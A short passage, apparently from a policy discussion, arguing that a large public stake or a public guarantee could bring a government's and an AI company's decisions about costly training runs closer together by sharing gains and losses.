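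A large public stake could make the two decisions more alike, because the government would gain from the same models as other shareholders. A public guarantee could do the same, because the company's leaders would have less reason to refuse an expensive training run if taxpayers would cover most of the loss.
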